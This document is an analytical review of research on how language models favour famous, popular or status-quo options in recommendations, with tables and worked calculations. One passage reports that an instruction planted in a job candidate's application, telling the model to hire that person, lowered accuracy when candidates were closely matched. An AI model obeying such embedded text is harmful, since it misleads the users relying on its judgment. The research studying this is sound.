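Text criticising the wrong product increased how often the model chose it almost as much as text praising it did. The effect came from simply mentioning the product. The increase was larger when the wrong product failed one of the user's requirements than when it only cost more.

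Mentioning a product in the prompt may work a little like exposure in training, by making its name easier to produce. That can't be the whole explanation, because reviews of the correct product did not raise its probability. That probability was already around 90% or more, so it had limited room to rise, but some increase was still possible.

The leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.7, did not take the shopping test. They took only a test of 24 everyday decisions at work, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. Without extra text, Claude chose the less cautious option 41% of the time. It did so 1% of the time after reading an account of things going wrong elsewhere, and 83% after an account of things going well. Averaged over the tasks, all eight models chose the less cautious option less than half the time after accounts of things going wrong and more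 than half the time after accounts of things going well. These results are less clearly errors, because an account of defects or delays could be weak evidence for caution, but a shift of 40 points is still a large response to a single anecdote.

Telling the five open models to evaluate the text critically only partly solved the problem. It reduced the effect of bad news by 37% but did not reduce the effect of good news. Some of the apparent improvement arose because the instruction made the models more cautious even when they had read nothing extra, which left less room for bad news to make a difference. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering made it more sensitive to good news.

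Zheng and colleagues suggest separating the search from the decision. One step would extract the facts relevant to the user's criteria, and another would choose in a fresh session containing only those facts. They have not tested this design, and the extraction step could leave out something important.

### Claims of popularity and prestige

Reviews of packaging are irrelevant by design, but a claim that many people use a product is harder to classify, since popularity can be a sign of quality. Tang and colleagues, whose job-candidate test was described earlier, also had models pick the best of five research papers or products, where the best option was only slightly better than the others. They then added a false claim to one of the weaker options. The table shows the percentage of correct picks before and after this change.

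| Claim added to a weaker option | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper: famous institution | 95 → 57 | 92.5 → 60 | 94 → 84 | 85 → 68 |
| Paper: popularity, such as 12,000 GitHub stars | 90 → 78 | 92.5 → 67 | 94 → 86 | 85 → 69 |
| Product: high sales | 84 → 55.5 | 86.5 → 62.5 | 86 → 66.5 | 89.5 → 71 |
| Job candidate: praise from a chief executive | 83.5 → 41.5 | 64.5 → 44 | 82 → 73.5 | 80 → 74.5 |

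Accuracy fell in all 16 comparisons, and that consistency is more convincing than the size of any single drop. Accuracy before the claim was added varies more than it should. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on unaltered lists ranged from 72% to 94% across the shopping tests, although the claims could not have affected those lists.

Giving these claims some weight was reasonable, as it was with the invented skincare trial. Remarks with no bearing on quality, such as an author's pledge to save polar bears, better test whether models can ignore irrelevant text. For job candidates, such remarks lowered the accuracy of all four models by 9 to 29 points, but for papers and products, they raised accuracy about as often as they lowered it.

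When the weaker job candidates were clearly weaker, neither the invented MIT degree nor any other claim changed GPT-4o's accuracy by more than half a point. Even an instruction planted in a weaker candidate's application, telling the model to hire that person, had no effect, although it had lowered accuracy by 23.5 points when the candidates were closely matched.

A warning about bias also helped. With it, GPT-4o lost 8.5 points instead of 19.5 because of sales claims, and 1 point instead of 10 because of famous names on a CV. This may not hold for newer models, since a similar warning backfired with some of them in the study by Jinadu and colleagues.

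### Existing plans and a stated country

A prompt can also specify which option is already in place. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), researchers there tested 11 models on more than 7,500 questions about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models answered yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new.

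*Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (ScholarPeer, 2026) describes a test that put the same trade-off to six chatbots in two framings. Describing a policy as existing multiplied the odds of a yes by about 4.5. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) reports that across 28,800 prompts, models were 7.5 times as likely to advise keeping the existing policy as changing it, even when that policy was bad for the climate.

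Favoring an existing policy differs from popularity bias because the prompt tells the model which policy exists, and that policy need not be famous. Some preference for existing plans is sensible, since changing them takes money and effort. But like popularity bias, this preference puts new options at a disadvantage. If a developer mentions that a project already uses one library, the model may be less likely to suggest another, even if the developer wanted to know whether to switch.

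The bias did not appear everywhere. ScholarPeer notes that advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear preference for the status quo.

Stating the user's country also changed the advice. The models recommended electric cars more often to a user in Norway, where electric cars make up a very large share of new sales, than to one in Canada. This is a sensible response to relevant information, but in both countries the models recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them.

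A model that repeated what is popular today would have matched the sales figures. The shortfall may be partly because much of a model's training text dates from years when fewer people bought electric cars. If so, the models were following past popularity, and naming the country corrected for only part of the change since then. Current sales are not necessarily the right target for individual advice, though, since a driver may have nowhere to charge a car. Seth Wynes, a professor at Waterloo, suggests that users ask the chatbot to make the case for something new.

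### An audit in three runs

Anyone can test how much a name still affects a model's choice once the model knows the requirements. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a team suspects that its assistant favours library A over library B. The team writes three versions of a question and asks each one 1,000 times, alternating the order of the libraries and keeping the instruction the same.

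| What the prompt contains | Share for A | Share for B | Odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Names, plus requirements that only B meets | 30% | 70% | 3 to 7 |
| The same requirements, with the names hidden | 5% | 95% | 1 to 19 |

Adding the requirements lowered A's share by 50 percentage points and divided its odds by about 9. The assistant's most common answer changed from A to B, so a team that looked only at that answer might conclude that the problem had gone away.

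But A does not meet the requirements, so the 30% of answers that still choose it are wrong. Hiding the names reduces that share to 5%. The names account for 25 of the 30 percentage points and multiply the odds of choosing A by about 8. The remaining 5% must come from something else, such as a misread requirement.

With the names hidden, the requirements favoured B by 19 to 1. If the assistant had given them the same weight when it could see the names, the starting odds of 4 to 1 for A would have become 4 to 19, giving A a 17% share. A's actual share was 30%, so besides its original preference for A, the assistant gave the requirements less weight when it recognised the libraries. With only 100 answers per version, chance could easily explain the gap, but with 1,000 it could not.

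This calculation assumes that the assistant would choose each option equally often without names or requirements, which another run could confirm. With the names, the assistant may also use facts missing from the descriptions, such as an add-on that lets A meet the requirements. In that case, some of the 30% are not errors. Including such facts in both descriptions would make the comparison fairer.

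To guard against the mistake in the popularity-ordered lists, the team could do another run with equally detailed requirements that only A meets. A's share should then rise above 80%. If it falls to about 30% again, the assistant is reacting to the presence of requirements rather than their content.

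## When favouring the well-known option makes the answer worse

A recommendation is hard to prove wrong when several options would have worked. But quiz questions each have one right answer, so researchers can count how often a famous name leads a model away from it. The cleaner tests of this kind find a real but fairly small effect, while some of the most striking figures result from how the questions were written. Medicines are a different case because two products can work equally well but have very different prices.

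### Six versions of each question

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) introduce PopMCQ, a set of 12,210 factual questions with four options each. They took the questions and right answers from four existing collections and had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers for each question, some famous and some obscure. They measured each answer's fame by its Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024. In one question, the right answer was Marie de' Medici, but the small model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois.

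Every question has six versions. The first five keep the same right answer and change only the wrong ones:

- baseline: three wrong answers picked at random
- popular trap: the three most famous wrong answers, all more famous than the right one
- gradient: three wrong answers of decreasing fame, all more famous than the right one
- direct contest: the most famous wrong answer and two moderately famous ones
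- reverse: three wrong answers less famous than the right one
- none of the above: one very famous wrong answer and two obscure ones, with "None of the above" as the right choice

The main experiment used 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and took the letter each model gave the highest probability as its answer. Separately, Abdallah and colleagues gave baseline, trap and reverse versions of 874 questions to GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the reasoning models o1-mini and QwQ-32B. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

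### Results that the design produces

In the popular trap, the correlation between the fame of a model's pick and whether the pick was right averaged −0.88. The right answer in this trap is always the least famous of the four options, so any wrong pick is more famous than the right one. This would produce a strong negative correlation even if fame had no influence on the model's picks. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that fame misleads models.

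A short calculation gives a rough idea of how strong. Suppose that every right answer has a lower fame score than every wrong one, and that no scores are tied. A model that is right a share p of the time then gets a rank correlation of

−√(3·p·(1 − p))

whatever the reason for its errors. Random guessing, with p at 0.25, gives −0.75. The 22 models were right 43.8% of the time, which gives −0.86. Some right answers are more famous than wrong answers to other questions, so the calculation is only approximate, but it leaves little of the −0.88 for a preference to explain.

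The same problem affects another of the study's main results. On questions that five of the models had already answered correctly without options, the models chose an option more famous than the right answer in 99.8% of their errors in the trap. Every wrong option was supposed to be more famous, so this figure should have been about 100% whatever the models preferred.

Abdallah and colleagues also say that models chose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time, but that figure is for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on one of the four collections, and it counts picks of the two most famous options. The average over all models and collections was 53.6%.

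This average is weak evidence of a real preference. The models were wrong 56.2% of the time, so the least famous of the three wrong options received under 3% of their picks, compared with about 19% if the errors had been spread evenly. But tied fame scores could produce the same result if three very famous options shared the top rank. Also, if the models favoured famous options that strongly, they should have done much worse in the trap than in the baseline.

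### Accuracy when only the wrong answers change

Comparing accuracy between versions is a better test, because the question and the right answer stay the same. These are the results on the 874 questions.

| Model | Baseline | Popular trap | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Phi-4 | 48.6% | 52.6% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
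| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 6.4 points in the trap condition, a net loss of about 56 questions. Gemini's fell by 7.4 points and o1-mini's by 5.6. Three drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and they are the study's best evidence that famous wrong answers reduce accuracy.

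The small models in the table either barely changed or improved. Across all 22 open models and four collections, average accuracy was 42.5% in the baseline, 43.8% in the trap and 43.3% in the reverse version. Making the wrong answers famous did not lower the open models' average accuracy.

Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous wrong answers can be easier to rule out because they may have little to do with the question. This could explain why the direct contest, with only one very famous wrong answer, lowered the average to 40.1%, while the trap, with three, did not lower it. In the trap, the famous answers' poor fit with the question may have helped the open models as much as the answers' fame hurt them.

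It is less clear why the stronger models' scores fell, since they should be at least as good at ruling out irrelevant answers. Weak models' scores have less room to fall, because guessing alone would give them 25%, but Phi-4 scored well above that and still gained four points. GPT-4o also rated the famous wrong answers as slightly more plausible than the obscure ones, with rank correlations of about 0.2, so plausibility may account for part of Claude's loss.

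### Errors that go both ways

Abdallah and colleagues point out that about 29% of the errors in the trap were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reverse version. They conclude that lack of knowledge can't explain these errors. However, answers changed in the other direction about as often. Averaged over the four collections, 16.4% of answers were wrong in the trap and right in the reverse version. Overall accuracy was half a percentage point higher in the trap, so about 16.9% must have been right in the trap and wrong in the reverse version.

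The two flows are almost equal, so the 29% figure is not evidence that fame caused the errors. A model guessing at random would correct 25% of its errors when it saw the question again with different wrong answers. Claude's accuracy, however, was 8.6 points higher in the reverse version than in the trap, so more of its answers changed in the direction that popularity bias predicts.

In the trap, five models correctly answered 52% of the questions they had got right without options. That is surprisingly low, but the published results again don't give their accuracy on the same questions with less famous wrong answers. Gemma-2-9B scored about the same on the questions it had answered correctly without options (33.5%) as on all 874 (33.6%). It apparently had trouble choosing the letter for an answer it could produce without options, a problem unrelated to fame.

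The "none of the above" version gives a cleaner estimate of how much models favour a famous name. Models chose the correct "None of the above" only 11% of the time and the famous name 34% of the time. That leaves 55% for the two obscure names, or about 27% each, so the famous name had a modest advantage over an obscure one. The models' tendency to pick a name when none was correct was a much larger problem.

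### Dividing out the popularity prior

Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction called PopDebias, which builds on the odds picture. It treats a model's probability for each option as a popularity prior multiplied by a belief about the content, then tries to divide out the prior. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate a bias strength b for the question from the model's confidence and the fame of the options. A small statistical model does this, after training on questions with known answers to predict how much more famous the pick is than the right answer.
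2. Multiply each option's probability by a weight of 1 − b × (the option's fame ÷ the highest fame on the list), then rescale the results to add up to one.
3. Move all the probabilities some way towards equal shares. This lowers the model's confidence without changing which option comes first.

In their worked example, b is 0.732 and C is the right answer. The last column gives the probabilities after the second step.

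| Option | Fame | Original probability | Weight | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 40% | 0.27 | 22% |
| B | 0.60 | 25% | 0.52 | 27% |
| C | 0.35 | 20% | 0.72 | 30% |
| D | 0.40 | 15% | 0.68 | 21% |

The correction changes the pick from A to C. Across the 22 models, it raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8% in the trap and from 42.5% to 49.6% in the baseline.

The gain in the trap is much less impressive than it looks. Someone who always picked the least famous option would score 100% without reading the questions, so any method that penalises fame will do well. Falcon-7B went from 26.5% to 76.2%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model's higher score can't all reflect information it already had. The product lists in the study by Hallak and colleagues had the same flaw.

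The correction could do harm when the famous option is right. If A had been the right answer in the example, PopDebias would have replaced a correct pick with a wrong one. Such errors are most likely when obscure answers are right more often in the training questions than in the questions users later ask.

The rise in average accuracy on the reverse version, from 43.3% to 45.8%, does not rule out this danger. The weights always count against the most famous option, so the correction can never move a pick towards it. If the right answer were always the most famous option, accuracy could only stay the same or fall. The gain must therefore come from questions for which Abdallah and colleagues could not build a reverse version and used the baseline instead.

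On the 874 questions, the open models' picks in the reverse version were slightly more famous on average than the right answers, so for many questions the right answer was evidently not the most famous option. Gains on the substituted questions could be hiding losses on the genuine ones. This also means that the reverse version understates the effect of fame, including for Claude.

The bigger difficulty for software recommendations is deciding how much of the prior to remove. If Django suits most of the projects people ask about, dividing out a preference for it discards useful information. PopDebias needs questions with right answers to estimate the bias, and few requests for a library have one. It also needs the model's probabilities, which most commercial services do not provide.

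Warning the model is easier but had mixed results. When Abdallah and colleagues told four open models that popular options might be wrong, accuracy in the trap rose by 2.8 points for Llama-3-8B and fell by 4.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. The other two models changed by less than two points.

### Knowing two numbers and still comparing by fame

A fairer test would make the famous option right half the time, so that always choosing it or always avoiding it would do no better than chance. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. It tested ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on ten kinds of comparison, including building height, city population and pepper heat.

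The researchers asked each comparison question in 12 ways, using six wordings with the names in both orders. They also asked the models for the two numbers separately, which shows whether a model that chose wrongly had the information to choose correctly.

For every model, comparing the numbers it gave led to the right answer more often than asking it to compare the options directly. Two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but did worse in the direct comparisons because they failed to use information they had.

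To find out what the models relied on instead, Lehmann and colleagues recorded four things about each comparison: whether the larger item was the more famous one, whether it came first, whether its name was more closely associated with words such as "longest", and whether the model's own numbers ranked the pair correctly. They then selected comparisons so that all 16 combinations of these factors were equally common. As a result, the more famous item was the right answer exactly half the time, and fame was unrelated to the other three factors.

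They measured each factor with a risk ratio, which is a model's accuracy when the factor points to the right answer divided by its accuracy when the factor does not. For fame, the ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25. At 1.25, a model that was right 50% of the time when the smaller item was more famous would be right 62.5% of the time when the larger item was more famous.

Fame had a consistent but moderate effect, and the order of the names mattered more. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred. Word association had the smallest effect, with ratios of about 1.05 to 1.15. The models' own numbers had a larger effect in larger models, with a ratio of about 1.5 in the largest.

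A simple formula using only fame, order and word association predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. Larger models relied on their numbers more, particularly when those numbers were accurate. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models did not rely more on accurate numbers than on inaccurate ones.

Judging which item is larger by which is more famous often works, because in ordinary data the more famous item often is the larger one. People remember Everest, for example, because it is the highest mountain. Goldstein and Gigerenzer's recognition heuristic works for the same reason. Relying on fame becomes a fault when the model has better information and does not use it, as when models ranked C++ above Python for a trading platform and then wrote the code in Python.

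The fault seems partly fixable. When Lehmann and colleagues let the models reason in writing before answering, models of all sizes used their numbers more consistently, and the gap between large and small models narrowed. Telling models to compare languages had a similar effect in the study by Twist and colleagues.

PopMCQ seems to contradict this, because its step-by-step prompt made little difference, but the models apparently had no room to reason. The prompt told them to think about each option and then ended with "Answer:", and the standard scoring method reads the next letter. The result for o1-mini is more relevant because that model reasons before it answers. It still lost 5.6 points in the trap, only slightly less than Claude.

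### Medicines with the same active ingredient

Fame can lead language models to answer quiz questions wrongly. *Large Language Models Show Product Name Convergence in Drug Recommendations*, by Sato, Ueda and colleagues, estimated the financial cost of this bias for medicines. The paper appeared in *Nature Health* on October 26, 2026.

The researchers asked five models to recommend drug products. Four were general models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and Meta's Llama 4), and the fifth was Google's medical model, MedGemma. The study, described in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026), used 123 combinations of a disease and a drug, and more than 177,000 fictional patients who differed in age, income and other characteristics. Each request named both the disease and the active ingredient, so the model only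 had to choose among products containing that ingredient. On average, US regulators had approved 5.5 such products.

On average, 97.5% of first choices went to a single product, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, which supported the research. With 5.5 products to choose from, equal shares would be about 18%, so the distance from equal shares is roughly 0.79, close to the maximum of 0.82.

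The five models gave about 880,000 answers, but this number overstates the evidence. Each of the 123 combinations of disease and drug had over 1,400 fictional patients, and a patient's income or age usually has little bearing on which company's version of a drug to choose. The study is therefore closer to 123 choices by each model, repeated many times, which is still plenty to show that the concentration is general.

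The models mostly chose brand-name drugs, and the favoured products tended to rank high in Google searches and have their own Wikipedia pages. Exposure to more text about these products could explain the preference, but brand-name products also usually reached the market first and have had the most advertising, so the study can't isolate the effect of that text. Drug naming may also contribute. A generic product often has no name beyond its ingredient and manufacturer, so a model asked to name a product may give the brand because it is the only distinctive name.

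Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*, reports that the models tended to overlook the most frequently prescribed products as well as recently approved ones. If popularity means actual use, the models tended not to recommend the most popular products. They seem to have favoured products that people write about, which in this case differ from those doctors prescribe. Some of the recommended products were no longer on the market, so those recommendations were plainly wrong.

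The researchers also simulated replacing the products in a set of real prescriptions with the models' choices. In the simulation, pharmacies' yearly costs rose by $55.6 million, roughly eleven times the original total. The original prescriptions must therefore have cost only about $5 million, so the increase is for a sample of prescriptions, not the whole country.

The actual increase would probably be smaller, because the simulation assumes that patients receive exactly the drug the model named. In the United States, pharmacists can often substitute a generic, and insurers often refuse to pay for a brand when a cheaper version exists. Even so, the results show that preferring a famous name can be costly when the options work equally well. A test that measured only whether the medicine would work would count almost all of these recommendations as correct.

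Asking for a cheaper or generic product only partly helped. Wanjek reports that when the models were told to prioritise cheaper products, they moved somewhat towards them, but their choices remained concentrated on a limited set. A user who mentions cost may therefore get a well-known generic rather than the cheapest one.

### From one right answer to several acceptable ones

Unlike quiz questions, most technical requests have several acceptable answers. If Flask, Django and FastAPI would all serve a small website well, choosing the most famous does the user no harm. An error rate from the popular trap is weak evidence of how well a model handles such requests, because the trap contains only cases where the famous options are wrong.

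The overall harm depends on how often the well-known options are wrong. Claude lost 6.4 points of accuracy in such cases. If they made up one request in ten, a model with the same loss would lose only about 0.6 points overall. Nobody has measured the true share for software, and it probably varies a lot between, say, a personal website and a trading platform.

Multiple-choice quiz results could also understate the problem, because the right answer is always among the options. A developer who asks for a library usually provides no list, so the model may never mention a suitable but obscure one.

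A good test of technical advice would use the balanced design from the comparison study. For example, a team could write 200 tasks, each with one firm requirement. In half of them, only the well-known library would meet the requirement, and in the other half, only a lesser-known one would. An assistant that always chose the well-known library would score 50%, as would one that always avoided it. If the assistant scored 95% on the first half and 80% on the second, a preference for well-known libraries may explain some or all of the 15-point gap. The second half could also be harder, so the team would repeat the test with the library names hidden to see whether the gap remains.

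The drug study's lesson about price applies more directly to technical products, because many of them are close substitutes. Two companies may host the same open-source database at very different prices. If an assistant always recommends the more famous host, the code will work and pass automated tests. The developer will notice the difference only on the bill, so a check on such recommendations has to include price.

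## Fairness to lesser-known options and the effect on technology choice

A poor recommendation harms both the developer who gets it and the makers of the options that the model passed over. If assistants never mention a good database host, the host misses customers it could have won, and everyone else may eventually have one fewer host to choose from. Whether this is unfair to the host depends on what share of the recommendations it should have had.

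### Four standards for a fair share

Suppose four companies host the same open-source database, and 100 developers ask an assistant to choose one. Host A has 70% of current projects and charges $30 a month, B has 20% and charges $25, and C has 10% and charges $20. All three are equally reliable. Host D opened last month and charges $25, but nobody knows yet how reliable it is.

| Standard | A | B | C | D | Average bill | Mainly protects |
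|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | $25.00 | makers of the options |
| Merit | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | $20.00 | the user |
| Current use | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | $28.00 | established makers |
| Ten picks reserved for the newcomer, the rest by merit | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 | $20.50 | the newcomer and the wider public |

Equal shares of recommendations protect makers from losing business for reasons unrelated to their product. Blankenstein and colleagues proposed drawing at random among suitable tools, which would achieve this. In this example, a random draw makes users pay an average of $5 a month more than they need to. But hosts with different prices are arguably not equivalent, in which case the equal-shares standard doesn't apply to this list. Much of the argument is therefore about which differences make tools non-equivalent.

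Choosing by merit serves the user and gives makers a reason to improve. But someone has to judge merit, and a model that relies on sellers' descriptions may reward false claims, as in the skincare trials. Under this rule, D also gets no recommendations while its reliability is unknown, so it may never get the customers it needs to show that it is reliable.

Matching current use is appealing as a neutral standard because it does not change the market. But it leaves users worse off than the other standards here, and it would preserve A's lead even if A had won it through advertising.

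Reserving some recommendations for D helps everyone learn about a new product, but the ten developers who get D take the risk and pay $5 more than they would for C. It would be reasonable for the assistant to tell them that D is new and let them decline.

The first three standards conflict in this example. Equal shares would also give D its ten picks, but merit and current use would not. An assistant can reduce the conflict by suggesting C for its price, A for its large following and D as a newcomer, but a coding agent that installs only one host has to choose. Favouring the maker's own product meets none of these standards, unless that product would have earned the pick anyway.

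### How a lead could feed itself

If the assistant picked A 90 times out of 100, A's share of recommendations would exceed even its share of current use. Developers who followed the advice would then increase A's lead. Gu and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, which they warn could make programming less diverse.

A simple calculation shows how the cycle could work. Let s be a tool's share of new projects, r the rate at which models recommend it, and f the fraction of projects that follow the model:

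next share = (1 − f)·s + f·r

Suppose the tool starts with 60% of new projects and models recommend it 90% of the time. In each round, a third of projects follow the model, and the rest choose the tool at the same rate as projects in the previous round. The tool's share in the next round is 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 90%, or 70%, and in the round after that it is about 77%. Each round closes a third of the remaining gap, so the share approaches 90%.

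This result depends heavily on what the other two thirds of projects do. The calculation assumes that they copy the current market, so when the model's advice raises the tool's share, they choose it more often too. If they instead have stable preferences, and 60% of them always choose the tool, its share rises to 70% and stays there.

The tool's share also depends on how the model's recommendations change with the market. The table shows this share under different assumptions, with a third of projects following the model in every case.

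| Assumption | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends the tool 90% of the time, others copy the market | 60% | 70% | 77% | 81% | 89% |
| Same model, but others keep their own preferences | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model matches current use, others copy the market | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model always multiplies the tool's current odds by six, others copy the market | 60% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
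| Model never recommends the tool, others copy the market | 60% | 40% | 27% | 18% | 1% |

A model that only reproduces current use neither increases nor reduces concentration. A model that exaggerates a tool's lead can eventually push that tool towards a 100% share. The last row resembles the case of Redux, which Claude Code never chose for managing application data. The same cycle can therefore reduce the use of a famous tool if models tend to choose something else.

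When the other projects copy the market, the fraction that follows the model affects only how quickly the leader's share approaches 90%. If a tenth of projects followed the model, the share would take about seven rounds to get halfway there. The calculation also assumes that all models give the same advice, that no better tool appears and that developers never tire of the leader. Some of these assumptions would fail in a real market within a few years.

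Lock-in could also make an early lead harder to reverse. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* points out that generated code may tie a project to one provider's services before the developer has deliberately chosen a provider. Moving the project later can be expensive.

### Developers who use AI try more libraries

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found that developers used a slightly wider range of libraries as they used more AI. One might expect the range to narrow if models steered everyone to the same few tools. The study covered more than 30 million contributions to open-source Python projects on GitHub from 2019 to 2024, made by 100,097 developers in the United States and 60,000 in China, France, Germany, India and Russia.

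GitHub doesn't reliably record which code came from a model, so the researchers trained a classifier to detect it. Most of their human examples were functions (self-contained blocks of code) from 2018, before capable models existed. To make matching AI examples, they had one model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description. Given one human function and one AI function, the classifier would rate the AI one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. The researchers used it to estimate that AI wrote 29% of American developers' Python functions by the end of 2024.

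Daniotti and colleagues then compared each American developer's output across quarters, allowing for trends that affected everyone. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more contributions and 2.7% more new combinations of libraries. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026) explains that a combination is new if the developer had not used those libraries together before. Nearly all the gain was among experienced developers.

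In an earlier version of the study, released in June 2025, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) reported that at 30% AI use, developers added 2.2% more libraries and 3.5% more combinations that were new to them. The number of combinations that nobody in the data had used before also rose, by about 3%. But the number of individual libraries that nobody in the data had used before did not clearly rise, and this is the measure closest to a new library's chance of adoption.

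The earlier version concluded that AI was expanding what programmers do, both individually and collectively. The article published in *Science* in January 2026 drops the collective claim and discusses only individual exploration.

The researchers also checked whether AI was just filling code with obscure libraries. The results changed little when they counted only the 5,000 most common libraries. This makes the finding more credible as a sign of useful exploration, but less reassuring for lesser-known options, because developers can explore a great deal within those 5,000.

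AI may not have caused the increase, because a developer who starts an unfamiliar kind of project may need both new libraries and more help from AI. The 2025 version includes a test on data from before 2022, when most apparent AI use would have been false alarms. The estimated effect on combinations new to the developer was 0.066, compared with 0.108 in the full data. The smaller figure was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to leave some doubt about how much of the later increase came from AI. However, errors in detecting AI use probably make the relationship look weaker than it is.

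The causal evidence is stronger for a related kind of exploration, working on more projects. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research by Hoffmann and colleagues on 187,489 developers. GitHub had used a cutoff in an internal ranking to decide who got free access to its Copilot assistant, so the researchers could compare similar developers on either side of it. Those with access worked on about 15 more repositories (stored software projects). Working on more projects probably exposes developers to more tools, though it doesn't show that they choose more varied ones.

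### What coding agents import

The diffusion data end in 2024, before coding agents were common. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Lukas Twist and Jie Zhang examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, Copilot and Codex. The pull requests were for 1,832 projects with more than 100 GitHub stars each.

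They counted imports and new dependencies. An import is a line that makes a library available in a file, and the project may already use that library elsewhere. A new dependency is a library that the agent adds to the project's list of required software.

| | TypeScript | Python | Go | C# | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 7,480 | 7,190 | 10,107 | 1,983 | 26,760 |
| Import any library | 40.0% | 37.8% | 12.6% | 45.5% | 29.5% |
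| Import an external library | 38.1% | 26.6% | 3.2% | 37.2% | 21.8% |
| Add a new dependency | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Different external libraries imported | 2,495 | 948 | 314 | 231 | 3,988 |
| Different new dependencies | 85 | 552 | 188 | 294 | 1,119 |

(TypeScript includes JavaScript.)

Twist and Zhang call this variety surprising because the models in the earlier library study used so few libraries. But that study used self-contained tasks, while this one covers 1,832 projects that had already chosen many of their own libraries. An agent fixing a bug in a project built on an obscure library will often import that library, even if it would have chosen a different one. In C#, the most common import was Avalonia, a desktop application framework, ahead of every testing library. A few projects that work on or with Avalonia could easily account for this.

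Agents can use many different libraries and still rely heavily on a few. React appeared in 1,013 TypeScript pull requests, or 36% of those that imported an external library. The testing library pytest appeared in 42% of the equivalent Python pull requests. The study has no matching sample of human pull requests, so it can't show whether agents' choices are more or less varied than people's.

Some of the common imports differ from the defaults in the earlier library study, where models strongly preferred Flask to FastAPI. Here, FastAPI appeared in 114 Python pull requests, while Flask was not among the ten most common imports, the tenth of which appeared in 52. The difference could be due to newer models or the projects' existing code.

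New dependencies are better evidence of what agents choose, but only 345 pull requests added any, with an average of about six each. Twist and Zhang note that much of the variety came from a few requests that created new projects. Their software may also have missed some additions because it read fragments of files. It found new dependencies in only 9 of the 7,480 TypeScript pull requests, which seems very low.

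If agents rarely add new dependencies, that would limit how quickly the feedback loop could work through them, because most of their work would leave a project's existing libraries in place. The few choices they do make could still matter for a long time, since developers and later agents tend to build on whatever a new project starts with.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared 117,062 dependency changes by agents and human developers, but its published results cover security, not how varied the choices were. Agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time, and their changes made projects slightly less secure overall, while human changes made them more secure.

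### A theory of unpaid maintainers

Lesser-known options could suffer even if agents chose perfectly fairly. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, present an economic model of how this might happen. "Vibe coding" is a common name for building software through an AI agent, which can select and combine packages for the user. They worry that people who use a package this way no longer read its documentation, report bugs or notice its maintainer's paid services, so the maintainer loses the attention that made the work worthwhile even as the package gains users.

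In the model, a developer pays to build a package, learns how good it is, and then shares it only if the expected reward covers the cost of sharing. Users choose packages partly by quality and partly by their own needs, so fame plays no role. AI has two opposing effects. It makes packages easier to use and cheaper to build, but only people who use a package directly reward its maintainer. If v is the share of use that goes through AI, then:

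reward per user = original reward × (1 − v)

The number of shared packages falls in the same proportion. If 70% of use goes through AI, the formulas give the following changes with Koren and colleagues' preferred values.

| | Only developers use AI to build packages | Users also rely on AI, and only direct use pays |
|---|---|---|
| Packages developed | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | no change | −70% |
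| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The results in the second column are so poor because AI reduces the cost of building a package by only about 12%, while the reward falls by 70%. The reward per user could fall by at most about 11% before fewer developers built packages. Koren and colleagues therefore suggest that AI companies share revenue with maintainers based on how much agents use each package.

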